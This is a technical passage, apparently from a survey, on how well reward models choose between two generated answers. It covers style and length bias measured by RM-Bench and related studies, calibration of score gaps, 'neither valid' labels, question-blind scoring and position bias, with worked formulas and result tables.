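Unlike best-of-two, reinforcement learning depends on the size of the score differences. If all the likely answers get nearly equal scores, training improves the generator very slowly, even when the order is perfect. Razin and colleagues built such a reward model by squeezing the true scores together while keeping their order. The generator improved more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models. Squeezing the scores wouldn't change which answer best-of-two picks, because their order stays the same.

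The proof leaves open how to rank imperfect models, which includes all real ones. When quality is a matter of degree, pair accuracy alone can't settle it. Suppose answer quality follows a bell curve and three reward models each rank 80% of pairs correctly:

| Pairs the model gets wrong | Gain from best-of-two, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| The 20% closest in quality | 0.53 |
| A random 20% | 0.34 |
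| The 20% furthest apart in quality | 0.07 |

A perfect chooser would gain 0.56, so the first model achieves almost all of the possible gain and the third almost none. When answers are either right or wrong, pair accuracy is enough to predict which reward model chooses well, provided each prompt is weighted by how many of its pairs contain one right and one wrong answer.

### Selecting or always taking the revision

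In agent tasks, where a language model uses tools to produce something like a spreadsheet or a report, one candidate is often a revision made after feedback. A reward model then has to beat the rule of always keeping the revision, which can be harder than beating a random choice.

Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engine*, compared these options on 50 office tasks and on 104 tasks from a benchmark called Claw-Eval. Their system produced three candidates per round: a fresh attempt, a revision guided by automatic checks, and an attempt guided by a separate module's suggestions. A jury of language models then ranked the candidates using the results of the checks. The figures are differences in points on a 100-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals:

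| Selection compared with | Office tasks | Claw-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| A random candidate | +1.83 [0.22, 3.61] | +2.36 [1.56, 3.20] |
| Always the revision | +1.11 [−0.34, 2.75] | +0.50 [−1.01, 2.21] |

Selection clearly beat a random choice, but both intervals in the second row include zero, so it may be no better than always taking the revision. On Claw-Eval, selection found a best candidate in 183 of 312 cases, while always taking the revision did so in 206. Selection's average score was still slightly higher because its mistakes lost fewer points on average.

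The checks had looked good by the usual measure because they avoided reversing the benchmark grader's order on more than 80% of pairs. This system isn't a pairwise-trained reward model, but it makes sense to compare one with always keeping the second answer whenever the two candidates come from different processes. If both are independent samples from one generator, that baseline is no better than choosing at random.

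### Testing a reward model on your own generator

The most direct test uses pairs from the generator that will actually supply the answers:

1. Collect prompts that represent the real workload.
2. Draw two answers to each, with the same temperature and instructions as in normal use.
3. Label every answer right or wrong without looking at the reward model's scores.
4. In the mixed pairs, count how often the reward model scores the right answer higher, with a tie as half.

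Let N be the number of prompts, M the number of mixed pairs and W the number of those the reward model gets right. A random choice would get half the mixed pairs right, so the estimated gain is

gain = (W − M/2) / N

For example, suppose 500 prompts produce 150 mixed pairs and the reward model gets 96 right. Pair accuracy is 64%, and the estimated gain is (96 − 75)/500, or 4.2 percentage points. Counting this way weights every prompt correctly.

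The sample needs to be fairly large. With 150 mixed pairs, the 95% interval for pair accuracy runs from about 56% to 72%, which corresponds to a gain of 1.9 to 6.5 points. Telling a model with 55% accuracy from a coin flip takes roughly 400 mixed pairs. A comparison of two reward models should test both on the same pairs and look at the ones where they disagree. If they disagree on 30 pairs and one model is right on 20 of them, a difference at least that large would happen by chance about one time in ten.

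If prompts are scarce, a developer can draw more answers to each and use every pair that has one correct and one incorrect answer. Eight answers with three correct give 15 such pairs. These pairs share answers, so the uncertainty depends more on the number of prompts than on the number of pairs. Reporting each type of task separately also helps, since an average can hide a weak category.

For requests with no single right answer, people can compare the two answers without knowing which one the reward model chose, and record how much better the preferred one is. This shows whether the reward model makes its mistakes on close pairs or on pairs where one answer is much better. Whatever the task, the test needs repeating when the generator changes, because a new generator makes different mistakes.

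## Why does style outweigh substance, and how often?

Style outweighs substance because it is easier to detect. The length of an answer is visible in the text, but checking whether the answer is correct may require solving the problem. How often style leads to the wrong choice depends mostly on the reward model. When researchers make the wrong answer longer or better formatted than the right one, many reward models pick the wrong answer about half the time, while the best does so about one time in fifteen.

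### How a mild preference becomes a strong one

The bias starts in the training data. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports how often the longer answer was the chosen one in three open preference datasets: 56% of the time in WebGPT's human comparisons, 60% in Stack Exchange answers ranked by upvotes, and 63% in RLCD, where a language model wrote one answer to be helpful and the other to be unhelpful.

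The training loss rewards anything that predicts the label, whether or not it has to do with quality. As a simplification, write the score as

score = (weight on substance × substance) + (weight on style × style)

If answer A is better in substance and answer B is better in style, B gets the higher score whenever

weight on style × B's style advantage > weight on substance × A's substance advantage

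How much weight a reward model gives to length or correctness depends on how well it can detect each one. Suppose annotators choose the longer answer 60% of the time and, when only one answer is correct, choose it 75% of the time. If the problems are so hard that the model identifies the correct answer only 60% of the time, its prediction of correctness matches the annotators' choice in 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 55% of those pairs. Length is then the better predictor of their choices.

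If the two clues are independent once the label is known, the loss is lowest when each clue's weight is the logarithm of its odds of matching the label:

score gap = 0.20 × substance clue + 0.41 × length clue

Each clue is +1 if it favours the first answer and −1 if it favours the second. When the first answer seems correct but is shorter, the gap is 0.20 − 0.41 = −0.21, so best-of-two keeps the second. Because best-of-two keeps whichever answer scores higher, these weights make it choose the longer one every time, even though the annotators had only a 60% preference for length. If this generator's longer answers are no more likely to be correct than its shorter ones, pair accuracy is 50%, although the network could have identified the correct answer 60% of the time.

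The same data do less harm on easier problems. If the network could identify the correct answer 95% of the time, the weight on the substance clue would be 0.97, and substance would outweigh style whenever the two conflicted. In a real reward model, the style term also depends on how much the two answers differ in style, so ten extra words matter less than three hundred.

Singhal and colleagues measured the effect in reward models that they trained on the three datasets. For each prompt they drew eight answers from one generator and calculated the correlation between length and score. If both follow bell curves, the correlation determines how often the longer of two answers gets the higher score:

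| Training data | Longer answer chosen in the data | Correlation of length and score | Longer answer wins best-of-two (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 56% | 0.72 | 76% |
| Stack Exchange | 60% | 0.55 | 69% |
| RLCD | 63% | 0.67 | 73% |

The preference for longer answers is weakest in WebGPT's labels but strongest in the reward model trained on them. That reward model was also the least accurate, agreeing with only 61.5% of held-out labels. This fits the explanation above, because a network that can't learn much about substance has little besides length to base its scores on.

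Singhal and colleagues also tracked each pair's score gap during training. Most gaps stayed near zero, which suggests that the models learned little from most of the data. In most pairs with large gaps, the annotator had chosen the longer answer. When a model was confidently wrong, it had nearly always favoured the longer answer where the annotator had chosen the shorter one. A large score gap can therefore simply mean that one answer is much longer.

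### Schrödinger's cat and the RM-Bench grid

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, built a benchmark to measure this effect. Their opening example asks about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. The scores come from a reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B:

| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition | Yes | 4.48 |
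| The same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" | No | 4.47 |
| The "entanglement" sentence plus a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics | No | 4.66 |

The wrong word lowers the score by 0.01, and the extra closing clause raises it by 0.19. Best-of-two would narrowly choose the right answer between the first and second, but would choose the wrong one between the first and third. The closing clause does nothing to answer the question, yet it changes the score nineteen times as much as the one word that makes the answer right or wrong.

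RM-Bench repeats this comparison on a larger scale, with 529 maths problems, 441 safety prompts, 228 programming tasks and 129 factual chat questions. For maths and programming, the researchers sampled GPT-4o several times and kept one correct answer and one wrong one, which gives the mixed pairs that best-of-two produces. For chat, they prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into good answers, and people checked the results.

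GPT-4o then rewrote every answer, so that each exists in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown (simple markup for headings, bold text and lists). The differences can be large. A correct chat answer averages 40 tokens in its concise form and 423 with Markdown. Comparing every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine combinations, which the benchmark groups into three splits:

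| | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct answer: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct answer: detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

On the normal split, both answers have the same style and differ only in substance. Style favours the correct answer on the easy split and the wrong answer on the hard split. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three.

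In 2024 none of the leading pairwise-trained models came close to that. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best average of nearly 40 models, scored 89.0% on the easy split, 74.7% on the normal split and 46.6% on the hard split. The 28-point drop from normal to hard means that changing the style turned at least 28% of comparisons from right to wrong. On the hard split it scored 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in programming, far below the 50% expected from guessing. On safety prompts, where the network only has to detect whether an answer refuses a request, it averaged 95.7% across the three splits. We would expect this pattern if style determines the choice when substance is hard to detect.

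Not every model favours elaborate answers. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model whose own probabilities served as scores, was biased towards plain ones. It reached 69.4% on the hard split and only 57.5% on the easy one.

### How much reward models have improved

The best reward models now do far better, but many others don't. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced a family of reward models trained on 26 million carefully filtered preference pairs. One experimental version also used pairs whose labels the developers had reversed. In September 2026, Wang, Donoway and Murfet, in *Patterning in Practice*, still described the family as the state of the art in resisting length and formatting bias. Their own starting point was a reward model trained in the ordinary way on an older public dataset, and it did slightly worse on the hard split than the 2024 leader:

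| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| The same, experimental version | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training (2026) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |

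The 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama versions were trained on the same 26 million pairs, yet they differ by 16 points on the hard split. So the bias also depends on the underlying language model, and good data alone doesn't remove it.

Older models are still in use. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models before applying its own correction, and they scored between 44.6% and 60.0% on the hard split. All five scored even lower on Arena-StyleConflict, a test built from people's votes on chatbot answers.

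A developer can't tell from an average score which kind of model they have. *RightDiff* (2026), like some other papers, reports RM-Bench accuracy averaged over the three splits. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B scores higher than ArmoRM-Llama3-8B on this average (72.2% to 69.2%) but lower on the hard split (47.8% to 55.8%).

The splits also give a rough idea of how much style bias reduces the gain from best-of-two. If the two answers differ in style as much as those in the benchmark do, and the correct one is the more elaborate half the time, pair accuracy is the average of the easy and hard scores. For the 2024 Skywork model that is 67.8%, against 74.7% when the styles match. The bias corrects some rankings but reverses more, because the model already ranks most pairs correctly without it. For a prompt that the generator solves half the time, the gain from best-of-two drops from 12.4 points to 8.9.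 For the experimental Skywork-Reward-V2 model, the gain would drop by less than one point.

Those figures probably overstate the loss for most generators. Two samples from the same model with the same instructions seldom differ as much as a 40-token summary and a 400-token essay with headings. The loss should be largest for inconsistent generators, such as one that sometimes answers in a sentence and sometimes writes a full guide.

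### Jargon, vagueness, flattery and confidence

RM-Bench varies only length and formatting. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tests five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. It also compares reward models' preferences with people's judgments of the same pairs to see whether people share those preferences.

A language model made each pair by rewriting an answer to have more of one feature, then rewriting the result to take the feature out. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite with the original, keeps traces of the rewriting from affecting the result. For an answer about the benefits of exercise, the jargon version replaced healthy blood pressure with "hemodynamic homeostasis", and the vague version replaced specific effects with general claims about health and well-being. For each feature, three people judged each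 of 100 pairs, and the majority decided.

The researchers tested four reward models, all trained on the same public Skywork dataset, and three judge models. Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Since guessing would give about 50%, this is weak agreement. The results for the reward models varied by feature:

- On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, so a coin flip would have matched people better.
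- On flattery they disagreed on 40.6% of pairs, although they chose the flattering answer about as often as people did. They were picking it for different prompts.
- On list structure they disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. The models chose the list about nine times out of ten, and so did people.

The last result shows that not every style preference should be called a bias, since people also have the 90% preference for lists.

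The training data again explains part of this. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The preference for jargon is slight and may not be for the jargon itself, since experts who write good answers also use technical terms. But when the researchers isolated the features, people mildly disliked them on average. The average correlation between a feature and people's choices was −0.12, while for a strong reward model it was +0.36.

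The three judge models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose flattering answers much more often than either people or the reward models did. Each prompt in the flattery test stated an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and the flattering answer agreed with it enthusiastically. The judge models chose that answer roughly 75 to 85% of the time, and people about 50%. All three models are now old, and each feature had only 100 pairs, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction of the difference.

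Confidence is also a style feature, and it is a particular problem when choosing between two answers. If one answer states a wrong date flatly and the other gives the right date with "I think", the hedge is easier to see than the error. Liu, Miao and colleagues list confidence, along with length and flattery, among the features that can earn a less correct answer a higher reward. There is less evidence on how people compare with reward models in judging confidence, and it is harder to say what the right preference would be. A confident tone is useful information when the generator is confident only about things it knows, but it misleads when the generator sounds equally sure of everything.

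Style can also lead to the right choice for the wrong reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. A judge model called both factually correct and picked the first for its better structure. A human reviewer also picked the first, but because the second contained historical errors. In the paper's tests, even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an explanation that didn't match the human reviewers' main points in 26% of its correct verdicts. Such verdicts count towards pair accuracy, but they would probably be wrong if the answer with the errors were better organised. A reward model gives no explanation, so only a test like RM-Bench can reveal the problem.

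### Is a preference for style a mistake?

If a question has one right answer, choosing a wrong answer because it is longer is a mistake. For other requests, whether length should count depends on what the user wanted. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often prefer thorough explanations and sometimes ask for a long answer. A reward model that ignored length completely would mispredict those people's preferences.

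Human preference and correctness can conflict. In tests by Frick and colleagues, always picking the longer answer matched most human votes on hard prompts but found the correct answer slightly less than half the time.

Singhal and colleagues tested length as the only criterion by drawing eight answers and keeping the longest. A panel of language models, simulating human annotators, then compared it with an ordinary answer. The longest answer won 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, 52% on RLCD and 57% on Stack Exchange. Only the last figure was clearly different from 50%. A perfect chooser with eight candidates would win 89% of the time. Longer answers may be slightly better on technical questions, but length is a poor substitute for judging quality.

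Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots, has a statistical method for separating style from substance. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add style terms to the Bradley-Terry model that ranks the chatbots:

P(A wins) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + style weights × style differences)

The style differences cover length and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. The length difference is divided by the two answers' combined length, so 20 extra tokens count much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. Fitting all the terms together estimates how strong each chatbot would look if both answers had the same style.

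With this correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect. Style had clearly won votes, but Li and colleagues interpret this cautiously because their data are observational. Writing out the reasoning makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right, so the regression may count some of the improvement as style.

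The method works only because each chatbot writes thousands of answers of different lengths, so the regression can compare a chatbot's results when its answer is relatively long with its results when it is relatively short. A single answer's length never changes, so the predicted votes would be the same however its appeal was divided between quality and style. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) makes this point about judge models that rank a fixed set of items. Comparisons alone can't separate an item's quality from the judge's preference for a certain presentation, so any correction rests on an extra assumption. Across 15 judge models, the paper found a strong preference for wordy answers in cheap models and none in frontier ones, so it recommends testing each judge rather than assuming a bias.

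### Why rankings can be right when single choices are wrong

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, found that rankings based on pairwise comparisons can be a useful guide to accuracy, even though style has so much influence. They took five benchmarks with known answers and had between 10 and 27 language models answer each one. Without showing judge models the right answers, they asked them to pick whichever of two answers they were more confident was correct. They then used a Bradley-Terry model to turn the verdicts into a ranking.

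On four of the five benchmarks, the judge's ranking differed from the ranking by accuracy on only 6 to 9% of model pairs. On the fifth, SimpleQA, the rankings differed on 20%. SimpleQA tests obscure facts, and the judge itself answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly. Correcting for length, formatting and a judge's preference for its own model family changed the rankings very little. In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't have decided the verdict.

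This doesn't contradict the RM-Bench results, because a ranking averages over many comparisons. Suppose model A answers a share p(A) of questions correctly and model B a share p(B). The judge picks the correct answer in a fraction a of mixed pairs and flips a coin otherwise. Then

A's win rate = 1/2 + (a − 1/2) × (p(A) − p(B))

If model A answers 70% of questions correctly, model B answers 60% correctly, and the judge picks the correct answer in 80% of mixed pairs, where only one answer is correct (a = 0.8), A wins 53% of comparisons. Over 1,000 questions, that puts A ahead about 97% of the time. The judge's mistakes on the other fifth of mixed pairs mostly cancel out in the ranking, but in best-of-two each one leaves a user with a wrong answer.

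By the same formula, formatting would reverse the ranking if it shifted the win rate by more than three points towards B. That is a small shift, and Arena's rankings did change when Li and colleagues corrected for style. But Arena's voters judge mostly open-ended answers and can vote for whichever they like, while Remeli and Hardt used questions with definite answers and asked about correctness.

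Style can even make a ranking more accurate. Weak models often keep going after they have answered and repeat themselves, which Remeli and Hardt call echo. On one benchmark, they detected it in 98% of the answers from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and in none of GPT-4o's. Echo also makes judges less likely to choose an answer. When the researchers added repeated text to an answer, the chance that OpenAI's o3 model would choose it fell from 65% to 29%. Penalising echo therefore correctly moves weak models down the ranking, even if the judge never checks a fact. Echo is a much less useful clue in best-of-two, because both answers come from the same generator and are about equally likely to contain it.

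When exactly one answer was correct, adding echo had no clear effect on o3's choice. That is encouraging, but the test used only 108 pairs and a strong reasoning model told to look for the correct answer. Most of the reward models tested on RM-Bench did not show this resistance.

Developers can use the mixed pairs they have already labelled to measure how much style affects their own system. They can split the pairs by whether the correct answer is the longer or the shorter one, then calculate pair accuracy for each group. Take the earlier example of a reward model that is right on 96 of 150 mixed pairs, or 64%. Suppose the correct answer is longer in 75 of those pairs, and the model gets 62 of them right, or 83%. It then gets only 34 of the other 75 right, or 45%, which is slightly worse than choosing at random.

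## What else goes wrong when there are only two candidates?

Even a reward model that ignored style would often return a wrong answer, usually because both candidates are wrong. Suppose a generator solves a problem half the time, and the reward model picks the correct answer in 80% of pairs that contain exactly one. The chosen answer will be wrong 35% of the time, 25% because both candidates are wrong and 10% because the reward model picks the wrong one. The gap between the two scores is also easy to misread. Small changes to the input, such as swapping the two answers or rewording the prompt, can change which answer wins.

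### When both answers are wrong

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the generator's two answers are "Sydney" and "Melbourne", both wrong. The reward model could score them 2.0 and 1.2, the same as the two sky answers, and the user would see "Sydney". Scores for each prompt include an unknown constant, so no score means "good enough" across prompts.

Both answers are wrong more often than a generator's average success rate suggests. If a generator solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, its average is 50%, but both answers are wrong in 41% of pairs. That figure would be 25% if it had a 50% chance of solving each problem.

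Annotators could report these cases, but the usual training format has no place for them. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that HelpSteer2-Preference, a public dataset, included the label "Neither response is valid", and that its developers dropped those pairs before training. Rho and Lee instead give annotators a third choice, rejecting both answers, and fix its score at zero. The chance that an annotator chooses answer A becomes

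P(choose A) = exp(r(A)) / (1 + exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where the 1 is exp(0), the term for rejecting both. Two pairs with the same gap can now lead to very different predictions:

| Scores of A and B | Choose A | Choose B | Reject both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.2 | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| −1.0 and −1.8 | 24% | 11% | 65% |

An ordinary pairwise-trained model would predict a 69% preference for A in both rows. With the third choice, a score above zero means that an annotator shown only that answer would probably accept it. The score still predicts what annotators would do, and they may accept a wrong answer if they don't notice the mistake.

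A system can use a zero point to decide when to decline to answer, but adding a second candidate can make it more likely to approve a bad answer. Suppose every answer the generator gives to a prompt is bad, and the reward model wrongly scores one in ten above zero. With one candidate, a bad answer passes 10% of the time. Best-of-two keeps the higher-scoring answer, so a bad answer passes 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time.

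Rho and Lee found the same effect in a toy experiment in which a small generator had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They used a sentiment classifier in place of human annotators. Across 1,000 prompts, the number of wrongly approved continuations rose from 104 with one candidate to 210 with 32, although average quality improved. The effect comes from hard prompts. On easy ones, a second candidate usually helps because a good answer is likely to outscore a bad one.

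### Comparing scores from different prompts

Another way to give scores an absolute meaning is to train on ratings of individual answers. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested what this adds. They used HelpSteer, a dataset with four answers to each prompt and a human helpfulness rating from 0 to 4 for each answer. For a reward model that predicts these ratings, the mean squared error on one prompt splits into two parts:

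loss = mean of (error − mean error)² + (mean score − mean rating)²

The first part covers differences among the answers to the prompt, and the second covers their overall level. Suppose two answers have ratings of 3 and 1 and scores of 13 and 11. The first part is zero because the ratings and the scores both differ by 2, but the second is (12 − 2)² = 100 because the average score is 12 and the average rating is 2.

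Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one version of the reward model on both parts and another on the first part alone. As a control, they trained a third version on both parts with the mean ratings shuffled among prompts. They trained each version five times at two sizes, using 5,239 prompts. Each model then scored the answers to 1,123 new prompts, and they kept the top-scoring 30% of the pooled answers.

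| Model size | Pair accuracy, trained with prompt means | Pair accuracy, trained without them | Loss in mean rating of the kept answers without prompt means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 73.4% | 74.2% | 0.095 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 75.3% | 76.1% | 0.118 |

The version without prompt means was better at ranking answers to the same prompt than the version with correct means, but the answers it kept were rated lower in all five runs at both sizes. The version with shuffled means also kept worse answers, so the benefit came from matching each mean to its own prompt.

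The version without prompt means is better for best-of-two by less than one percentage point, but it is worse for tasks that compare across prompts, such as filtering training data or deciding whether a winning answer is good enough to use.

Scores from pairwise-trained models still help somewhat in comparing answers to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six existing reward models, three of them pairwise-trained, and subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt. This can't change which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher. But when they again kept the top 30% across prompts, the mean rating fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, with the largest drop for a pairwise-trained model. That model's scores must have partly reflected which prompts had good answers, even though its training objective didn't require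 this.

Reward model scores are too unreliable for accepting or rejecting answers with a fixed threshold. On HelpSteer prompts, a threshold that kept 30% of answers in one half of the data kept 26 to 35% in the other half. On the later HelpSteer2 dataset, the same threshold kept 46 to 60% for five of the six models. Some of this increase could reflect better answers, but prompt length also affects scores. In one comparison, all 17 released models gave lower average scores to answers to longer prompts, while human ratings showed no clear difference. A fixed threshold would therefore reject more answers for users who write long prompts, even if those answers were no worse.

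### What the score gap means

A large score gap doesn't mean that the chosen answer is probably correct, because both candidates may be wrong. If the question is what the capital of Australia is and the candidates are "Sydney" and "Melbourne", the winner will be wrong however large the gap is. A small gap also doesn't mean that the winner is probably wrong, since if both candidates are correct, the winner must be too.

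The gap also doesn't measure how much better one answer is. If two answers differ only by a typo, and 95% of annotators choose the one without it, the gap that fits their choices is 2.9. If 60% of people strongly prefer an answer and the other 40% strongly dislike it, the gap is only 0.4.

The gap between the two scores may be inaccurate even as a prediction of preferences. A model is calibrated if the outcomes it predicts with 70% probability happen 70% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2. The study turned the four scores for each prompt into probabilities that each answer was the best, and compared these with the benchmark's labels. More accurate models were generally better calibrated, but the link was weakest in maths and precise instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest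 that one small slip can make an answer to these tasks completely wrong, so confidence is a poorer guide to correctness for them.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* recommends an extra calibration step when someone needs a probability from a reward model. For best-of-two, a developer could fit this step on labelled mixed pairs. Suppose the reward model is right on only 70% of mixed pairs with a gap near 2, where the formula predicts 88%. Dividing every gap by 2.4 lowers that prediction to 70% without changing any choice. The calibrated probability still applies only when exactly one answer is correct. At p = 0.5, if the size of the gap is unrelated to whether the pair is mixed, the chosen answer at that gap is correct with probability 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 60%.

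A small gap is ambiguous in a different way, because the right response depends on its cause:

| Cause | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The answers are equally good or equally bad | Two correct explanations in different words | Take either, if they are good enough |
| People disagree | A long and a short answer about whether gold or silver makes a better gift | Find out what this user wants |
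| The input is unfamiliar to the reward model | Two programs in a language missing from its training data | Ask a stronger judge or a person |

The gift example comes from *Diverging Preferences*, in which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets where several people had compared each pair. After excluding pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found that annotators disagreed about the winner on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Most of these disagreements were a matter of taste. In samples the researchers examined by hand, length contributed to 38% and 44% of the disagreements, while mistakes in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%.

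Reward models don't reliably give small gaps to ties. On one of the datasets, Zhang and colleagues calculated the average predicted preference for whichever answer the reward model scored higher:

| Reward model | Annotators agreed on a winner | Most annotators called it a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 84% | 76% |
| Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels | 79% | 66% |
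| Bradley-Terry model trained on every annotator's label | 67% | 58% |

The prediction for a tie should be close to 50%. The Skywork model's 76% corresponds to a gap of about 1.2, even though most people saw no difference. Training on every annotator's label brought the predictions for ties closer to 50%. But the gaps were still about as large when annotators disagreed about the winner as when they agreed, so a large gap is weak evidence that people agree.

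One remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Zhang and colleagues found that this made disputed pairs easier to identify, raising AUROC by 0.16 over standard reward models. Training such a model requires data with several labels per pair. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four such datasets, with the share of annotators who chose each answer as the label.

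Detecting unfamiliar input requires a different test. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024), Lou, Yan and colleagues trained three reward models with different random seeds and treated large differences between their scores as a sign that the models lacked relevant knowledge. This test can mislead when the models are trained on pairwise preferences, because such models may differ only by a constant added to every score, as Xu and colleagues explain in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. If three models score the sky answers 2.0 and 1.2, 7.0 and 6.2, and −3.0 and −3.8, their scores for the first answer differ by up to 10 points, but they all give the same gap of 0.8 between the two answers. Lou and colleagues largely avoided this problem by training on ratings. With pairwise-trained models, developers should compare the gaps instead of the individual scores.

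Xu and colleagues used a single pair model that also estimates how far a pair is from its training data, and sent the most unfamiliar pairs to a judge model. The pair model ranked pairs less accurately as this distance grew. Lou and colleagues caution that disagreement among people and a lack of knowledge in the model are usually hard to tell apart in practice.

### Choosing a solution without the question

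Suppose the prompt is "Maria has 20 euros and buys three tickets at 4 euros each. How much does she have left?" One solution calculates 3 × 4 = 12 and gives 12 as the answer. The other also subtracts 12 from 20 and gives 8. The arithmetic in both is correct, so you can only tell that the first solution stopped too early by reading the question.

A different team, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested how much reward models for mathematics depend on the question. Generators wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model scored them with part of its input removed or changed. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved across four maths benchmarks when the reward model chose among four solutions:

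| Input to the reward model | Qwen2.5-Math 7B generator | Llama 3.2 1B generator |
|---|---|---|
| No selection, one solution | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.2 | 31.8 |
| Full solution without the question | 65.3 | 29.8 |
| Question and second half of the solution | 64.4 | 29.5 |
| Question and first half of the solution | 65.0 | 30.5 |
| A different question and the full solution | 65.0 | 25.4 |

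The Llama column is more informative because selection gains little with the stronger generator. Selecting with the reward model gained 7.0 points with the full input and still gained 5.0 without the question, but only 0.6 with the wrong question. With eight candidates and the wrong question, selection did slightly worse than taking a single solution.

The researchers also replaced the numbers in the question with random ones. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this changed the scores more than removing the question or replacing it with a different one. Removing all the steps and leaving only the final answer changed the scores more than removing the question or half the steps.

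Xu, Dong and colleagues conclude that the reward models mainly check whether a solution is consistent, rather than whether it solves the problem. The results show that much of the ranking works without the question, but the reward models clearly reacted to a question that didn't match. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that solutions usually repeat the problem's numbers and state what they are calculating, so a reader can often work out the question from the solution.

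These reward models learned from labels of correct and incorrect solutions, so the results may not apply to models trained on pairwise preferences. Current general-purpose reward models do detect answers to the wrong question. On the Focus subset of *RewardBench 2*, which tests this, the top model was almost always right. The Maria example is harder because both solutions start from the right prompt, but one is based on a misreading of it.

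### When the order of the answers matters

When a pair model or judge model favours the answer in one position, its choices get worse. Suppose position alone decides 30% of mixed pairs, and the model is right on 80% of the others. Two independent samples are equally likely to be correct, so the model is right on half of the pairs that position decides. Its accuracy on mixed pairs is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 71%. At p = 0.5, the gain from best-of-two drops from 15 points to 10.5.

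Position bias does more harm when the second candidate is always a revision of the first. A bias toward the first position then leads to keeping too many originals, and a bias toward the second leads to accepting too many revisions.

Xu and colleagues, whose pair model also measures unfamiliarity, ran it in both orders when using it, as they had in training, and calculated

corrected gap = (p(prompt, A, B) − p(prompt, B, A)) / 2

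This works because we can treat the model's output as a preference for the first answer over the second, plus a bonus c for coming first. If g is the preference for answer A over B, the output is g + c with A first and −g + c with B first. Subtracting the second output from the first and halving the result leaves g.

The model might score A 1.5 higher than B when A comes first, but B 0.5 higher than A when B comes first, so the verdict depends on the order. Averaging A's lead over the two orders gives a corrected gap of (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5 in favour of A and removes the bonus for coming first, which was 1.0. This correction works even if the bonus differs from pair to pair, but it requires a second pass through the model. The corrected verdict can still be wrong, but it no longer depends on the order of the answers.

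Shuffling the answers takes less compute but is less effective. In their best-of-n tests, Srivastava and colleagues put the candidates in random order, compared the first two, and then compared each winner with the next candidate. With two answers, this is one comparison in a random order. It keeps position from systematically favoring originals or revisions, but position still determines some choices.

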